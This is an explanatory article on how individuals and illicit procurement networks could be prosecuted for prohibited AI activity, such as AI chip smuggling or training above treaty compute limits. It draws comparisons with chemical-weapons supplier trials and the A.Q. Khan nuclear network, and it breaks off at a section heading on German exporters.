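# Prosecuting individuals and illicit procurement networks for prohibited AI activity

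## What does it mean to prosecute someone for prohibited AI activity?

Prohibited AI activity is conduct involving AI systems, chips or computing power that a law or an international agreement forbids, either outright or without a license. Shipping restricted chips to the wrong country is one example. Training a model above a size limit would be another, if states ever agreed on a limit. Prosecuting someone for such conduct means charging a named person with a crime in a particular country's courts. Governments can also fine companies, sanction foreign states or send inspectors into data centers, but prosecution targets the individual who placed the order, ran the training code or gave the instruction.

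Prosecution matters because most proposals to limit the strongest AI systems are for agreements between states, while individuals do the buying, smuggling and engineering. Several legal steps separate an agreement from a prison sentence, and a government that backs a prohibited project can block most of them.

### From treaty to crime

When a state breaks a treaty, the other states can protest, retaliate or withdraw, but in most legal systems an individual commits no offense unless a legislature has made the conduct a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this in Article VII(1), which requires each member state to forbid people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, including by "enacting penal legislation" (quoted in Dodge, *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, 2013). The United States complied with a separate statute,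 which the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) summarizes as outlawing the possession or use of toxic chemicals except for peaceful purposes. American prosecutors charge poisoners under that statute, not under the convention.

In the United States this second step is close to compulsory. Courts apply some treaties, called "self-executing", without a further statute, but according to Dodge the general rule is that even these cannot create a federal crime. The government once prosecuted a man for violating American treaties without any statute to rely on, in Henfield's Case of 1793. The prosecution failed, and Congress passed the Neutrality Act the next year. Lawyers usually read two Supreme Court decisions, from 1812 and 1816, as having settled the matter, but Marty Lederman, replying to Dodge, argued that no Supreme Court case establishes the limit. Some other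 countries do give treaties direct effect in criminal law, and have done so with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A president cannot easily fill the gap either. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (2014) describes Medellín v. Texas, in which the Supreme Court held that the president could not make a judgment of the International Court of Justice binding in domestic law without legislation from Congress.

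A statute may cover less than its words suggest. Federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, who had put irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law did not reach her conduct, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to cover such ordinary local crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, three justices would have held that the treaty power gave the federal government no authority to punish Bond at all. A statute that creates an AI crime by copying broad treaty language runs the same risk, at least when the conduct is minor.

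States and courts also judge on different evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, points out that if a state refuses to cooperate with verification, other states could presume that it has broken the rules. An American jury is not allowed to infer guilt from a defendant's silence. A finding that is good enough for sanctions could therefore be useless at trial, and it might not identify any individual to prosecute.

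### What the law forbids in December 2026

No treaty in force bans any AI training. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which had 21 signatories by June 15, 2026. It aims to make the use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026), not to limit training. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it on May 15, 2026, but the EU is not a member of the Council. The list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which runs to June 2026, gives no date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification.

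Talks on AI weapons have produced less. A UN conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 with scores of countries agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but not committing to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Prosecutors therefore work with older crimes, chiefly smuggling and breach of export controls, which bar certain goods, software or knowledge from going to certain places, people or uses without a government license. In a typical recent case, the owner of a technology company was arrested in California on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers allegedly smuggled to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork, and the accused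 faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

These crimes concern the movement of hardware, but one part of American export law applies more directly to training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls, warned companies in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that helping to train a model can require a license. The warning covers any support, contract work or employment by a "U.S. person" that may assist AI training for a party headquartered in China or certain other countries, if the person knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Proceeding without a license can lead to civil or criminal enforcement. The requirement depends on the model's use rather than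 its size, so it would cover a small model for weapons design but not an enormous one for a shopping assistant.

### How large is a training run?

Proposals to ban training outright mostly define the forbidden act by size, and the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A developer trains a language model by feeding it text in fragments called tokens and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the model (one multiplication and one addition). It costs about four more on the way back, when the computer works out how to adjust each parameter. That gives a rule of thumb:

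total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP.

Whether that would be a crime depends on where a legislature draws the line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP need monitoring and those above 10^24 are prohibited, so the example would use more than six times the permitted compute. The limit is strict, as developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to an estimate MIRI cites. The draft puts its duties on states, which must neither conduct such training nor permit it within their jurisdiction, and leaves each state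 to set up or empower a domestic agency to enforce the rules.

The same arithmetic shows why chips are central to enforcement. If one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, the example run would need 2,000 of them for three months. MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, and the run would take about 30 years on those 16. MIRI puts the price of 16 at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 2,000 would cost around $60 million. Someone has to order the chips, pay for them and take delivery, and each step leaves records that a prosecutor can use.

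FLOP counts have a known weakness as a legal threshold, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a run as only "sometimes a proxy for risk," and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

### The vocabulary of export control

A few terms recur in almost every chip case. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes a license as the bureau's authorization for an export, a reexport (a shipment onward from one foreign country to another) or some other regulated activity. The end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, not a freight forwarder or other middleman. A dual-use item has both commercial and military or proliferation applications, like a chip that can train either a chatbot or a targeting system. People in the trade use "dual-use" loosely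 for everything under the bureau's rules, although those rules also cover some purely commercial goods.

The central wrong is diversion, which BIS (2012) describes as the redirection of an item from the authorized user and purpose to unauthorized ones. It often happens during transshipment, when a carrier unloads goods in one country, typically in a free trade zone, on the way to another. Transshipment is good cover because it is legal and routine. The bureau's warning signs from that time included a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. Its 2025 list includes a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the servers it is buying.

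A front company acts as the buyer to hide the real one. In one Florida case, prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake realty company in Tampa to ship Nvidia chips to China (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The method is used for other goods too. In 2023, three US agencies warned that using middlemen to hide the true end user was among the most common ways to evade controls on Russia (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Government agencies point out red flags that may signal evasion*).

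### Who might stand trial

Procurement agents and brokers buy controlled goods for someone who could not lawfully get them. The nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan relied heavily on them, and they appear in most of the chip cases too. In a New York case from March 2026, the accused include a marketing executive who allegedly looked for Chinese customers over WeChat and, with two partners, tried to order servers in the name of phony buyers in Thailand.

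Supplier firms and their staff, who make or sell the hardware, may be deceived or may be part of the scheme. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion plan to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Gerut reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case.

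Engineers assemble the cluster, write the training code and keep the run going. Their daily work looks the same as lawful AI research, which makes them harder to charge than someone with a forged certificate.

Officials order the project and pay for it. They would matter a great deal under an AI treaty, because Scher and Thiergart expect states to be involved in the major AI projects of the future and treat well-resourced states as the main threat to any agreement. The official who gave the order bears most of the blame but rarely comes within reach of a foreign court. Prosecutors can more easily reach the broker, who has bank accounts, suppliers and travel plans abroad but may not know what the chips are for.

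### What a case needs

A criminal case needs six things, all at once. A foreign project with a state behind it puts strain on every one.

1. The conduct must be a crime in law when the accused does it. A government that sponsors a forbidden training run is unlikely to have outlawed it at home.
2. A court must have jurisdiction, the legal power to try that person for that act. If foreign staff train a model on foreign soil, the prosecuting country may have no link to the crime except the origin of the chips.
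3. The accused must be in custody, since American courts, among others, will not normally open a trial without the defendant. The sponsoring state will rarely hand over its own engineers.
4. Prosecutors need evidence that they can show in court. The training logs and payrolls sit in buildings that the state guards, and what outsiders do know may come from spies.
5. They must prove intent, meaning what the accused knew and meant to do. A state can split up the work so that few people ever learn the size or purpose of the run, and can assure them all that it is legal.
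6. The sentence has to matter to the person who faces it. Twenty years in an American prison is a remote prospect for someone who never leaves a country that honors the work.

Smugglers who live in the United States present far fewer of these problems. In the New York case, the alleged conduct was already a crime, the court clearly had jurisdiction, and one defendant was arrested within days while the other two surrendered. As evidence of intent, prosecutors have a message in which one defendant allegedly wrote "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

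Prosecutors cannot count on getting messages like that from inside a secret state laboratory. The most likely substitute is testimony from people who worked there. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and staff interviews would probably work well as checks on an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Criminal liability could encourage or discourage testimony, because an engineer who fears prison has a reason to testify in exchange for leniency but also a reason to hide having worked there.

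## Can any international court try a person for breaking an arms control agreement?

No international court can currently try a person for breaking an arms control agreement. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, but only for a short list of crimes that does not include breaking such an agreement. The law comes closest after someone has used a forbidden weapon, when national courts have convicted the businessmen who supplied it, in one case more than seventeen years after the last delivery.

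### What the International Criminal Court can try

The International Criminal Court (ICC) works under the Rome Statute, a treaty that states adopted in 1998. Article 5 limits the court to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression (International Criminal Court, 2021). Aggression means, roughly, an invasion or similar armed attack on another state, and only people able to direct a state's political or military action can commit it.

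Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to use certain weapons. Each clause on a particular weapon begins with the word "employing", and the clauses cover poison, gas, expanding bullets, biological agents, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind. A soldier who fires a gas shell in a war therefore commits a war crime, but making the gas or paying for the stockpile is not itself a war crime. The article does not name nuclear weapons. Judges cannot fill these gaps, because Article 22 forbids them to extend a crime by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity.

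The chemist becomes liable only if someone fires the shell or tries to. Article 25 covers anyone who assists a crime, including by "providing the means for its commission", but only if the crime is committed or attempted. The helper must also act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A trader who wants only money could argue that this purpose was missing, although a neighboring clause covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime, knowing what the group intends.

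The same article gives the court jurisdiction over "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a chip distributor or an AI company could not be a defendant, though its directors could.

Under Article 12, the ICC can normally act only if the crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's national. The UN Security Council can refer other cases, but any of its five permanent members can veto a referral, and three of them (the United States, China and Russia) do not belong to the court. The court's membership is also shrinking. According to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026), it had 125 members on November 23, 2026, but seven had begun the one-year process of leaving. Four of the seven acted after July, when the United States opened a campaign to "dismantle the court". The United States has also sanctioned a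 dozen of the court's staff, and Chad's foreign minister said an American official had asked the country to reconsider its membership (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*). This hostility is an obstacle to having the ICC hear AI cases, because many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

### What weapons treaties do instead

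Weapons treaties leave criminal law to their members. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the forbidden work on its territory, but does not mention crimes or penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member to pass penal laws, which must also cover what its own nationals do anywhere in the world.

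Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Julian Robinson, an arms control researcher at the University of Sussex, wrote *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004) to close a gap in both existing conventions. They pointed out that neither convention obliges a state to prosecute a foreigner on its soil who did the forbidden work elsewhere. Neither has any provision on extradition. If a weapons scientist's own government approves of the work, the scientist can visit other member states without either treaty requiring anyone to act.

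The Security Council imposed a broader duty in April 2004, soon after the Khan network was exposed. Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, whichever treaties it has joined. It requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors making, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against helping or financing these activities. However, it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A freelance broker fits that definition, while an employee of a government weapons laboratory probably does not. A resolution on AI with the same wording would cover smugglers but not the staff of the state projects they supply.

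The nuclear terrorism convention of 2005 is stricter about what happens to a suspect. Under its duty to extradite or prosecute, a member that finds a suspect on its territory and does not extradite must send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The convention makes it an offense to possess radioactive material, or to make or possess a nuclear device, with the intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage. It therefore covers possession before any attack, which the Rome Statute does not. But an engineer who breaks a limit on training because a larger model might cure diseases has no such intent. The convention exempts the official activities of a state's military forces to the extent that other international law governs them.

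States have been slow to write these duties into their own law. Meselson and Robinson reported in 2004 that only a minority had enacted criminal legislation on biological and chemical weapons. Many more have done so since, but in the early 2020s dozens of members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still lacked complete laws. Similar gaps would help chip smugglers, since a smuggler who can choose the route needs only one transit country that lacks a suitable criminal law.

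### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

Meselson and Robinson proposed a new treaty that would have required states to prosecute or extradite people suspected of work on these weapons. The Harvard Sussex Program, which the two men directed, began drafting it in 1996 and consulted legal scholars at workshops over the next two years. The program published the text in *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998), with an editorial that cited the same duty in existing treaties on hijacking, sabotage of aircraft and hostage taking.

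The draft makes it an offense for any person to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use a biological or chemical weapon. It is also an offense to build a factory for such weapons, order the work or assist it "in any way". The accused have a defense if they reasonably believed that the convention did not prohibit their conduct. Having acted officially, under orders or in line with national law is not a defense.

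National courts would have been responsible for enforcement. Each member would have had to investigate reports that a suspect was in its territory, take the person into custody if the facts warranted it, and then either extradite or prosecute. These duties would have applied regardless of the suspect's nationality or where the crime took place. This is a form of universal jurisdiction, the power of a court to try a crime that has no link to its own country. A scientist from a non-member country could therefore have been arrested while visiting a member country.

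Some governments showed interest. The Netherlands presented the draft to a legal working group of the Council of the European Union in January 2002, and Britain listed the idea that April among eleven possible measures against biological weapons. By November the British Foreign Office was ready to see the draft "taken forward". Meselson and Robinson thought that the UN General Assembly's legal committee could agree on a text in about a year, but that negotiation never took place. According to the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law*, international law still does not make individuals criminally liable for what the two weapons conventions prohibit.

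The draft never came to a vote, so governments did not have to explain their objections, but its terms suggest what those may have been. It defines a biological weapon largely by purpose, as agents of types and in quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A foreign prosecutor might therefore have arrested a government's biodefense scientists and then decided whether their research was really defensive. States with nuclear weapons may also have feared the precedent. Resolution 1540 soon gave governments much of what they wanted against terrorists and brokers without exposing their own officials. If these were the reasons, they would apply more strongly to AI, because the same laboratories do civilian and military work and the largest powers have the most staff to protect from prosecution.

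### Suppliers convicted after the weapons were used

Courts have punished suppliers without any such treaty, as accomplices to their customers' crimes. The classic case came before a British military court in Hamburg in March 1946. Bruno Tesch owned a firm that sold Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas for killing lice and other vermin, to customers including the SS. Prosecutors charged Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's gassing technician Joachim Drosihn with supplying gas that killed Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

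Zyklon B had a lawful use, so the trial was contested only over whether Tesch knew it was being used to kill people. *The Zyklon B Case*, the law report of the trial, describes the prosecution's evidence. A former bookkeeper testified to having seen a report by Tesch in 1942 about a meeting with army leaders, who planned to kill Jews with prussic acid. According to the report, Tesch had proposed using the gas in a closed space, as for vermin, and had offered to train the SS. One stenographer remembered reading in a travel report that Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin. Another said Tesch had told her directly that it was being used that way. Prosecutors also relied on the quantity supplied to Auschwitz, which had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

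Tesch denied all knowledge. His lawyer argued that a large camp could need that much gas for disinfection, and that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. The case against Weinbacher depended more on his position, because he had full authority over the business while Tesch was traveling, for up to 200 days a year. The court acquitted Drosihn, whose lawyer had argued that he knew nothing and had no control over supply.

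Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq thiodiglycol, the raw material for mustard gas, during its war with Iran. He bought more than 1,100 tons of it in the United States and Japan, moved it through companies in several countries, and was the Iraqi government's only supplier after 1984. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops and civilians and against Kurds in northern Iraq. The European Court of Human Rights set out these facts in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), which rejected van Anraat's complaint about his conviction.

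Dutch prosecutors charged Frans van Anraat with complicity in genocide and in war crimes, and the outcome of both charges depended on what he knew. On the war crimes, the Court of Appeal in The Hague reasoned that he knew his chemical went into mustard gas, and that he knew the buyer, Iraq, was fighting a long war and had already used the gas. He was therefore aware that Iraq would use it again in the ordinary course of events, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Prosecutors did not have to show that he wanted anyone gassed, and the judges accepted that he acted purely for profit.

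The genocide charge failed. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and some international tribunals have held that an accomplice must know the killers had that intent. Dutch law requires only that the accomplice knowingly accepted a reasonable chance that they had it. The appeal judges found too little evidence to meet even the Dutch test, so they did not have to choose between the two. Depending on what a supplier knew, the same deliveries can therefore make him guilty of one crime but not of a more serious one.

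Under Dutch law, Van Anraat's help did not have to be indispensable to the crime, as long as it made the crime easier. He had in any case supplied at least 38 percent of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988, and all of it from 1985. He received 15 years at trial in 2005 and 17 on appeal, which the Supreme Court reduced by six months because the proceedings had taken too long.

Van Anraat argued that Dutch courts had no jurisdiction because the Netherlands took no part in the war. The Supreme Court answered that the country's War Crimes Act gave its courts universal jurisdiction over these offenses. Van Anraat was Dutch, so the prosecution of a foreigner is a clearer example of that power. Rechtspraak's *International crimes cases*, a list from the Dutch judiciary, includes an Afghan general who had run his country's military intelligence service and sought asylum in the Netherlands in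 1992. A Dutch court later sentenced him to twelve years for torture committed in Afghanistan.

The human rights judges also rejected van Anraat's claim that the law had been too vague to warn him. They held that by the 1980s customary international law (rules that bind states through settled practice) already prohibited using mustard gas in war between states. They added that people who trade for a living can be expected to take special care over the legal risks.

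Prosecutors could use the same reasoning against someone who supplies chips for an AI system that then helps to commit an atrocity. They would have to connect the hardware to the system and the system to the crime, and show that the supplier foresaw the crime. This would be difficult but may be possible, given how much van Anraat's judges inferred from his knowledge of the customer. But prosecutors could not use complicity to punish the supply itself. If Iraq had kept its mustard gas in storage, neither of the charges against van Anraat would have stood. An agreement that limits AI training is meant to stop a dangerous system from existing at all, and a conviction that is possible only after a disaster comes too late for that purpose.

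### Could building a superintelligence be a crime against humanity?

Few proposals for AI agreements have tried to solve this at the international level. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a literature in which the response to a breach is sanctions, escalation to the Security Council, or a technical arrangement that lets signatories shut down one another's AI infrastructure. But in the annotated version of MIRI's draft treaty, a note to *Article IX* suggests that, besides domestic penalties, the parties might explore expanding crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". The draft defines ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

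The suggestion is a single sentence, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* opens with an admission that its writers are not "well-versed in international law". The suggestion is still worth testing, because crimes against humanity can be committed in peacetime and the Rome Statute does not exempt officials.

Article 7 as it stands does not cover training a prohibited AI model. It applies only to listed acts, including murder, extermination, enslavement, torture and "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. Training a model is none of these, at least while nobody has been hurt. The act must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and the accused must know of the attack. The statute defines such an attack as the repeated commission of listed acts under the policy of a state or organization. A government laboratory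 or a company might well have a policy of training prohibited models, but there would be no attack without the listed acts.

The general rule on intent in Article 30 is another obstacle. A person intends a result only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Van Anraat would probably meet that test, but it would not cover an engineer who believes that a superintelligence will most likely be safe and accepts a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone. That engineer is reckless, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and Article 30 normally requires more than recklessness. Charging the engineer with an attempt would not help, because an attempt also requires intent.

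The phrase "at the expense of the people of Earth" in the MIRI note can be read in two ways. If it means wanting to harm them, the crime would cover almost no one who works on AI. If it means going ahead despite the danger, states would be creating a new crime with a lower standard of intent, not expanding an old one. In dealings between states, the draft treaty assumes that unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A criminal court could not safely adopt that assumption, because Article 66 of the statute presumes the accused innocent and puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor. It would be simpler to punish exceeding the limit, whatever the motive, but that looks like a licensing offense, and many governments would object to listing it alongside extermination.

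If MIRI is right, however, that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, building one is at least as grave as any crime on the existing list, and it makes no sense to wait for victims before prosecuting. The statute already punishes direct and public incitement to genocide even if no genocide follows. States could apply the same logic to AI if they first agreed about the danger, but they have not.

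Any member of the International Criminal Court (ICC) may propose adding a crime to the court's list, and after at least three months the members vote on whether to take up the proposal. Adopting it requires consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of all members, which is 84 of the present 125 states, or 79 of 118 once the seven pending departures are complete. Even then, under Article 121(5), the change takes effect only for members that accept it. The court may not try the new crime if it is committed by nationals of a member that has not accepted the change, or on that member's territory. Members used this procedure in 2010 to extend the ban on using poison and gas to civil wars.

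A state that wanted to train a forbidden model could therefore easily avoid the court's jurisdiction. A member could decline the amendment or, if it had already accepted it, leave the court on a year's notice, though it would still have to cooperate in proceedings begun before it left. The United States and China would not need to do anything, because the court cannot try their engineers for work done in their own countries unless the Security Council refers the case, and both countries can veto a referral.

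A separate treaty on the Harvard Sussex model would avoid some of these problems. It would not need a vote at the ICC, and it could define the offense by the size of the training run, without mentioning attacks or extermination. Any member could arrest a visiting engineer, even one whose own country had not joined, though a state employee might be able to claim immunity. The sponsoring government could still easily protect its engineers from arrest by keeping them from traveling.

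## What happened to the people in the A.Q. Khan network?

Most people in the A.Q. Khan network never faced a court. The network, which sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, had more than 50 key members, according to Albright and Rietz in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. After its exposure in 2003, courts in four countries convicted seven of Khan's main associates, six of them through plea deals. Only one of the seven still had prison time to serve after the verdict. Pakistan pardoned Khan. The network's brokers and engineers worked for governments that wanted the goods, and suppliers to a prohibited AI project probably would too.

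### How the network worked

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a bomb needs a much higher share. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 separates from the lighter uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them into chains called cascades, with pipes to feed the gas in and draw it off.

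Khan learned enrichment technology in the Netherlands, where he worked from 1972 for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, and translated secret documents about its centrifuges. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and soon began building an enrichment plant there. *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* (Ricke, 2012), a study for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, explains that Khan also knew which firms supplied Urenco. He placed orders with those firms through friends he had made in Europe, including the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and the German engineer Heinz Mebus.

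These purchases were for Pakistan's own bomb. Khan and some of his suppliers later sold the same technology to other governments. Iran began buying centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, and North Korea received enrichment technology. Libya's purchases are the best documented, because Libya gave up its program and opened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors.

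According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but the Libyans thought it too demanding. They bought technical information from the network between 1989 and 1991, and in 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 they tried two machines of a more advanced type, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. The order included the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems for a whole plant. The network also gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

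The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or other entities made or shipped the equipment. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman living in Malaysia, managed the orders and payments. Scope, a Malaysian engineering firm, made centrifuge parts for him. Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco supplied goods and expertise in Switzerland, Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges worked on the piping for the Libyan plant, which the German engineer Gotthard Lerch had helped design.

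By June 2003 the Tinners were also working for the CIA. That October, Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, though IAEA officials said they missed another container of parts on board, according to the Arms Control Association. On November 10, CIA and British MI6 officers asked the Malaysian police for help with the network, as described in the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). Libya publicly renounced its weapons program on December 19.

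### Charges, verdicts and time served

| Person | Charge | Court and plea | Outcome | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Nuclear espionage | Dutch court, 1983, in his absence | Four years, overturned in 1985; Pakistani pardon in 2004 | No prison; several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | None | None | Detention without trial in Malaysia | Four years |
| Gotthard Lerch | Export control offenses | Stuttgart, 2008; guilty plea | Five and a half years; payment of €3.5 million | About two years, all before the verdict |
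| Gerhard Wisser | Nuclear manufacturing and export offenses, forgery | Pretoria, 2007; guilty plea | 18 years, suspended; confiscation of assets | None after the verdict; three years of house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | Five nuclear and nonproliferation offenses | Pretoria, 2008; guilty plea | 13 years, suspended | None after the verdict |
| Friedrich Tinner | Breach of the War Matériel Act | Bellinzona, 2012; guilty plea | Two years, suspended | Five months, before the verdict |
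| Urs Tinner | Breach of the War Matériel Act | Bellinzona, 2012; guilty plea | 50 months | 50 months, before the verdict |
| Marco Tinner | Breach of the War Matériel Act | Bellinzona, 2012; guilty plea | 41 months | 41 months, before the verdict |
| Henk Slebos | Five export violations | Alkmaar, 2005; Amsterdam on appeal, 2009 | 18 months, six of them suspended; fines | 12 months to serve |

The Dutch authorities could have stopped Khan before the network existed. Ruud Lubbers, who was economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in an interview that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983. According to WISE, an antinuclear group, the conviction was overturned two years later because it was unclear whether he had ever received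 the summons. Prosecutors did not renew the charges because nobody could serve him a summons in Pakistan, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

Khan confessed in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him but put him under house arrest. A new government relaxed the terms in 2008. Khan then withdrew the confession, saying that Musharraf had made him a scapegoat and that the government had known everything. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that Pakistan still refused to let foreign governments or the IAEA question him. A Pakistani court lifted the formal house arrest in 2009, and Khan died in 2021.

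Malaysia never charged Tahir but held him from May 2004 until June 6, 2008 under its Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial, according to the Taipei Times (2008). He spent longer in custody than almost anyone a court convicted. After his release, he needed permission to go out at night and had to report to the police every week, Lanka Business Online reported. One official reason for the arrest was that the affair could have brought economic sanctions on Malaysia (Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*). The police cleared Scope, a firm partly owned by the prime minister's son, saying it had not known that its parts were for centrifuges.

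Lerch's trial opened in a Mannheim court in March 2006 and ended in a Stuttgart court in October 2008. He admitted helping to design and produce the piping systems. The U.S. Consulate Frankfurt cable *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) explains why he served no more time in prison despite a sentence of five and a half years. The judge credited him with 22 months of pretrial custody, took off another year because the proceedings had lasted too long, and left the rest as probation. Lerch also had to pay €3.5 million, roughly what he was thought to have earned from the network.

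The charges against Lerch carried up to 15 years in prison. Under German law, the serious cases that warrant such a term include exporting nuclear weapons material as part of a group committed to doing so. But on the day of the verdict, the prosecutor said Lerch had helped Libyan interests without being a member of Khan's network (DW's *Nuclear Advice*, 2008). *Arms Control Today* reports that the German government could not substantiate that he had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons program.

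Wisser did not go to prison, although his sentence looks the harshest. He pleaded guilty to seven counts in Pretoria in September 2007. According to South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007), the counts covered work for Libya from 1999 to 2003, the manufacture and export of three autoclaves (vessels that heat the uranium compound into a gas) for Pakistan in the mid-1990s, and forged order forms for vacuum equipment. His prison terms of ten, five and three years were all suspended. He received three years of supervision at home, lost assets of €2.8 million and 6 million rand, and had to cooperate with investigators. His lawyer told reporters that he was "very pleased because he's not going to jail" (Oneindia (2007)). Expatica (2008) reported that Geiges, who was gravely ill with cancer, made a similar deal five months later and agreed to testify in other cases.

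The Tinners admitted to knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons program from the late 1990s until June 2003. DW's *Swiss court ends nuclear puzzle* (2012) reports that all three left the courtroom free. The sons had already served their terms, because Swiss courts had kept them in custody during the investigation for fear they would flee. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, write that the judges regarded the father as the ringleader and could not understand why the deal gave him such a light penalty. The court thought all the penalties were too low, at about 20 percent of the maximum.

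Slebos had been a close friend of Khan since they were students in Delft. A court in Alkmaar convicted him of sending five kinds of goods, including graphite and bearings, to a purchasing arm of Pakistan's enrichment program without a license (Slijper (2005), in *Key Khan network middleman convicted*). It sentenced him to a year in prison with eight months suspended, and the appeal court raised the time he had to serve from four months to twelve. The verdict covered only a small part of his trade. The Dutch authorities had known about his dealings with Khan since the late 1970s, according to *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman* (2009), a statement by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade.

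### German exporters before the network's exposure

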